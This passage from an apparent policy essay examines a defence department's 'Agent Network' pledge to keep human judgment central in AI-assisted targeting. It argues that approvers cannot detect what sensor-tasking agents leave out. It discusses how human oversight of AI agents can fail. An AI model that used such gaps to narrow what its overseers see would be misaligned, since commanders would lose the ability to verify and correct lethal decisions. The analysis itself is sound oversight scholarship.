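Officials can also point out that no one has proposed giving the decision to the agent. When the Department of War launched Agent Network, it promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". It also said the project would undergo rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight, and would uphold American legal and ethical obligations.

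The promise matters legally because it leaves an identifiable person with the duty to verify. An approver who can refuse a strike can prevent a death even when the file is poor. Refusing whenever the evidence seems weak would protect the family at the compound even if nobody filmed the yard, but it would also let some real militia cells escape.

But authority to decide does not give the approver a way to discover what is missing. Agent Network has no documented role in sensor tasking, which may be why the release does not address missing looks. It does promise "clearly presented options", but someone who receives a clear option has little reason to suspect a gap, and the selection-neglect experiments suggest that even people who know about a gap often fail to allow for it. The same department's January 2026 strategy, as quoted by Davidovic, calls for AI agents "from campaign planning to kill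 chain execution", so software may soon do more of the work that precedes the decision.

If the department extended the promise to tasking agents, it would need to specify what a commander can find out and do before deciding. A commander who knew which times and places went unwatched, and had authority over a sensor and enough time to use it, could meet the substance of the duty to verify. According to the release, commanders will get faster access to better information, but it does not mention telling them what the agents left out.
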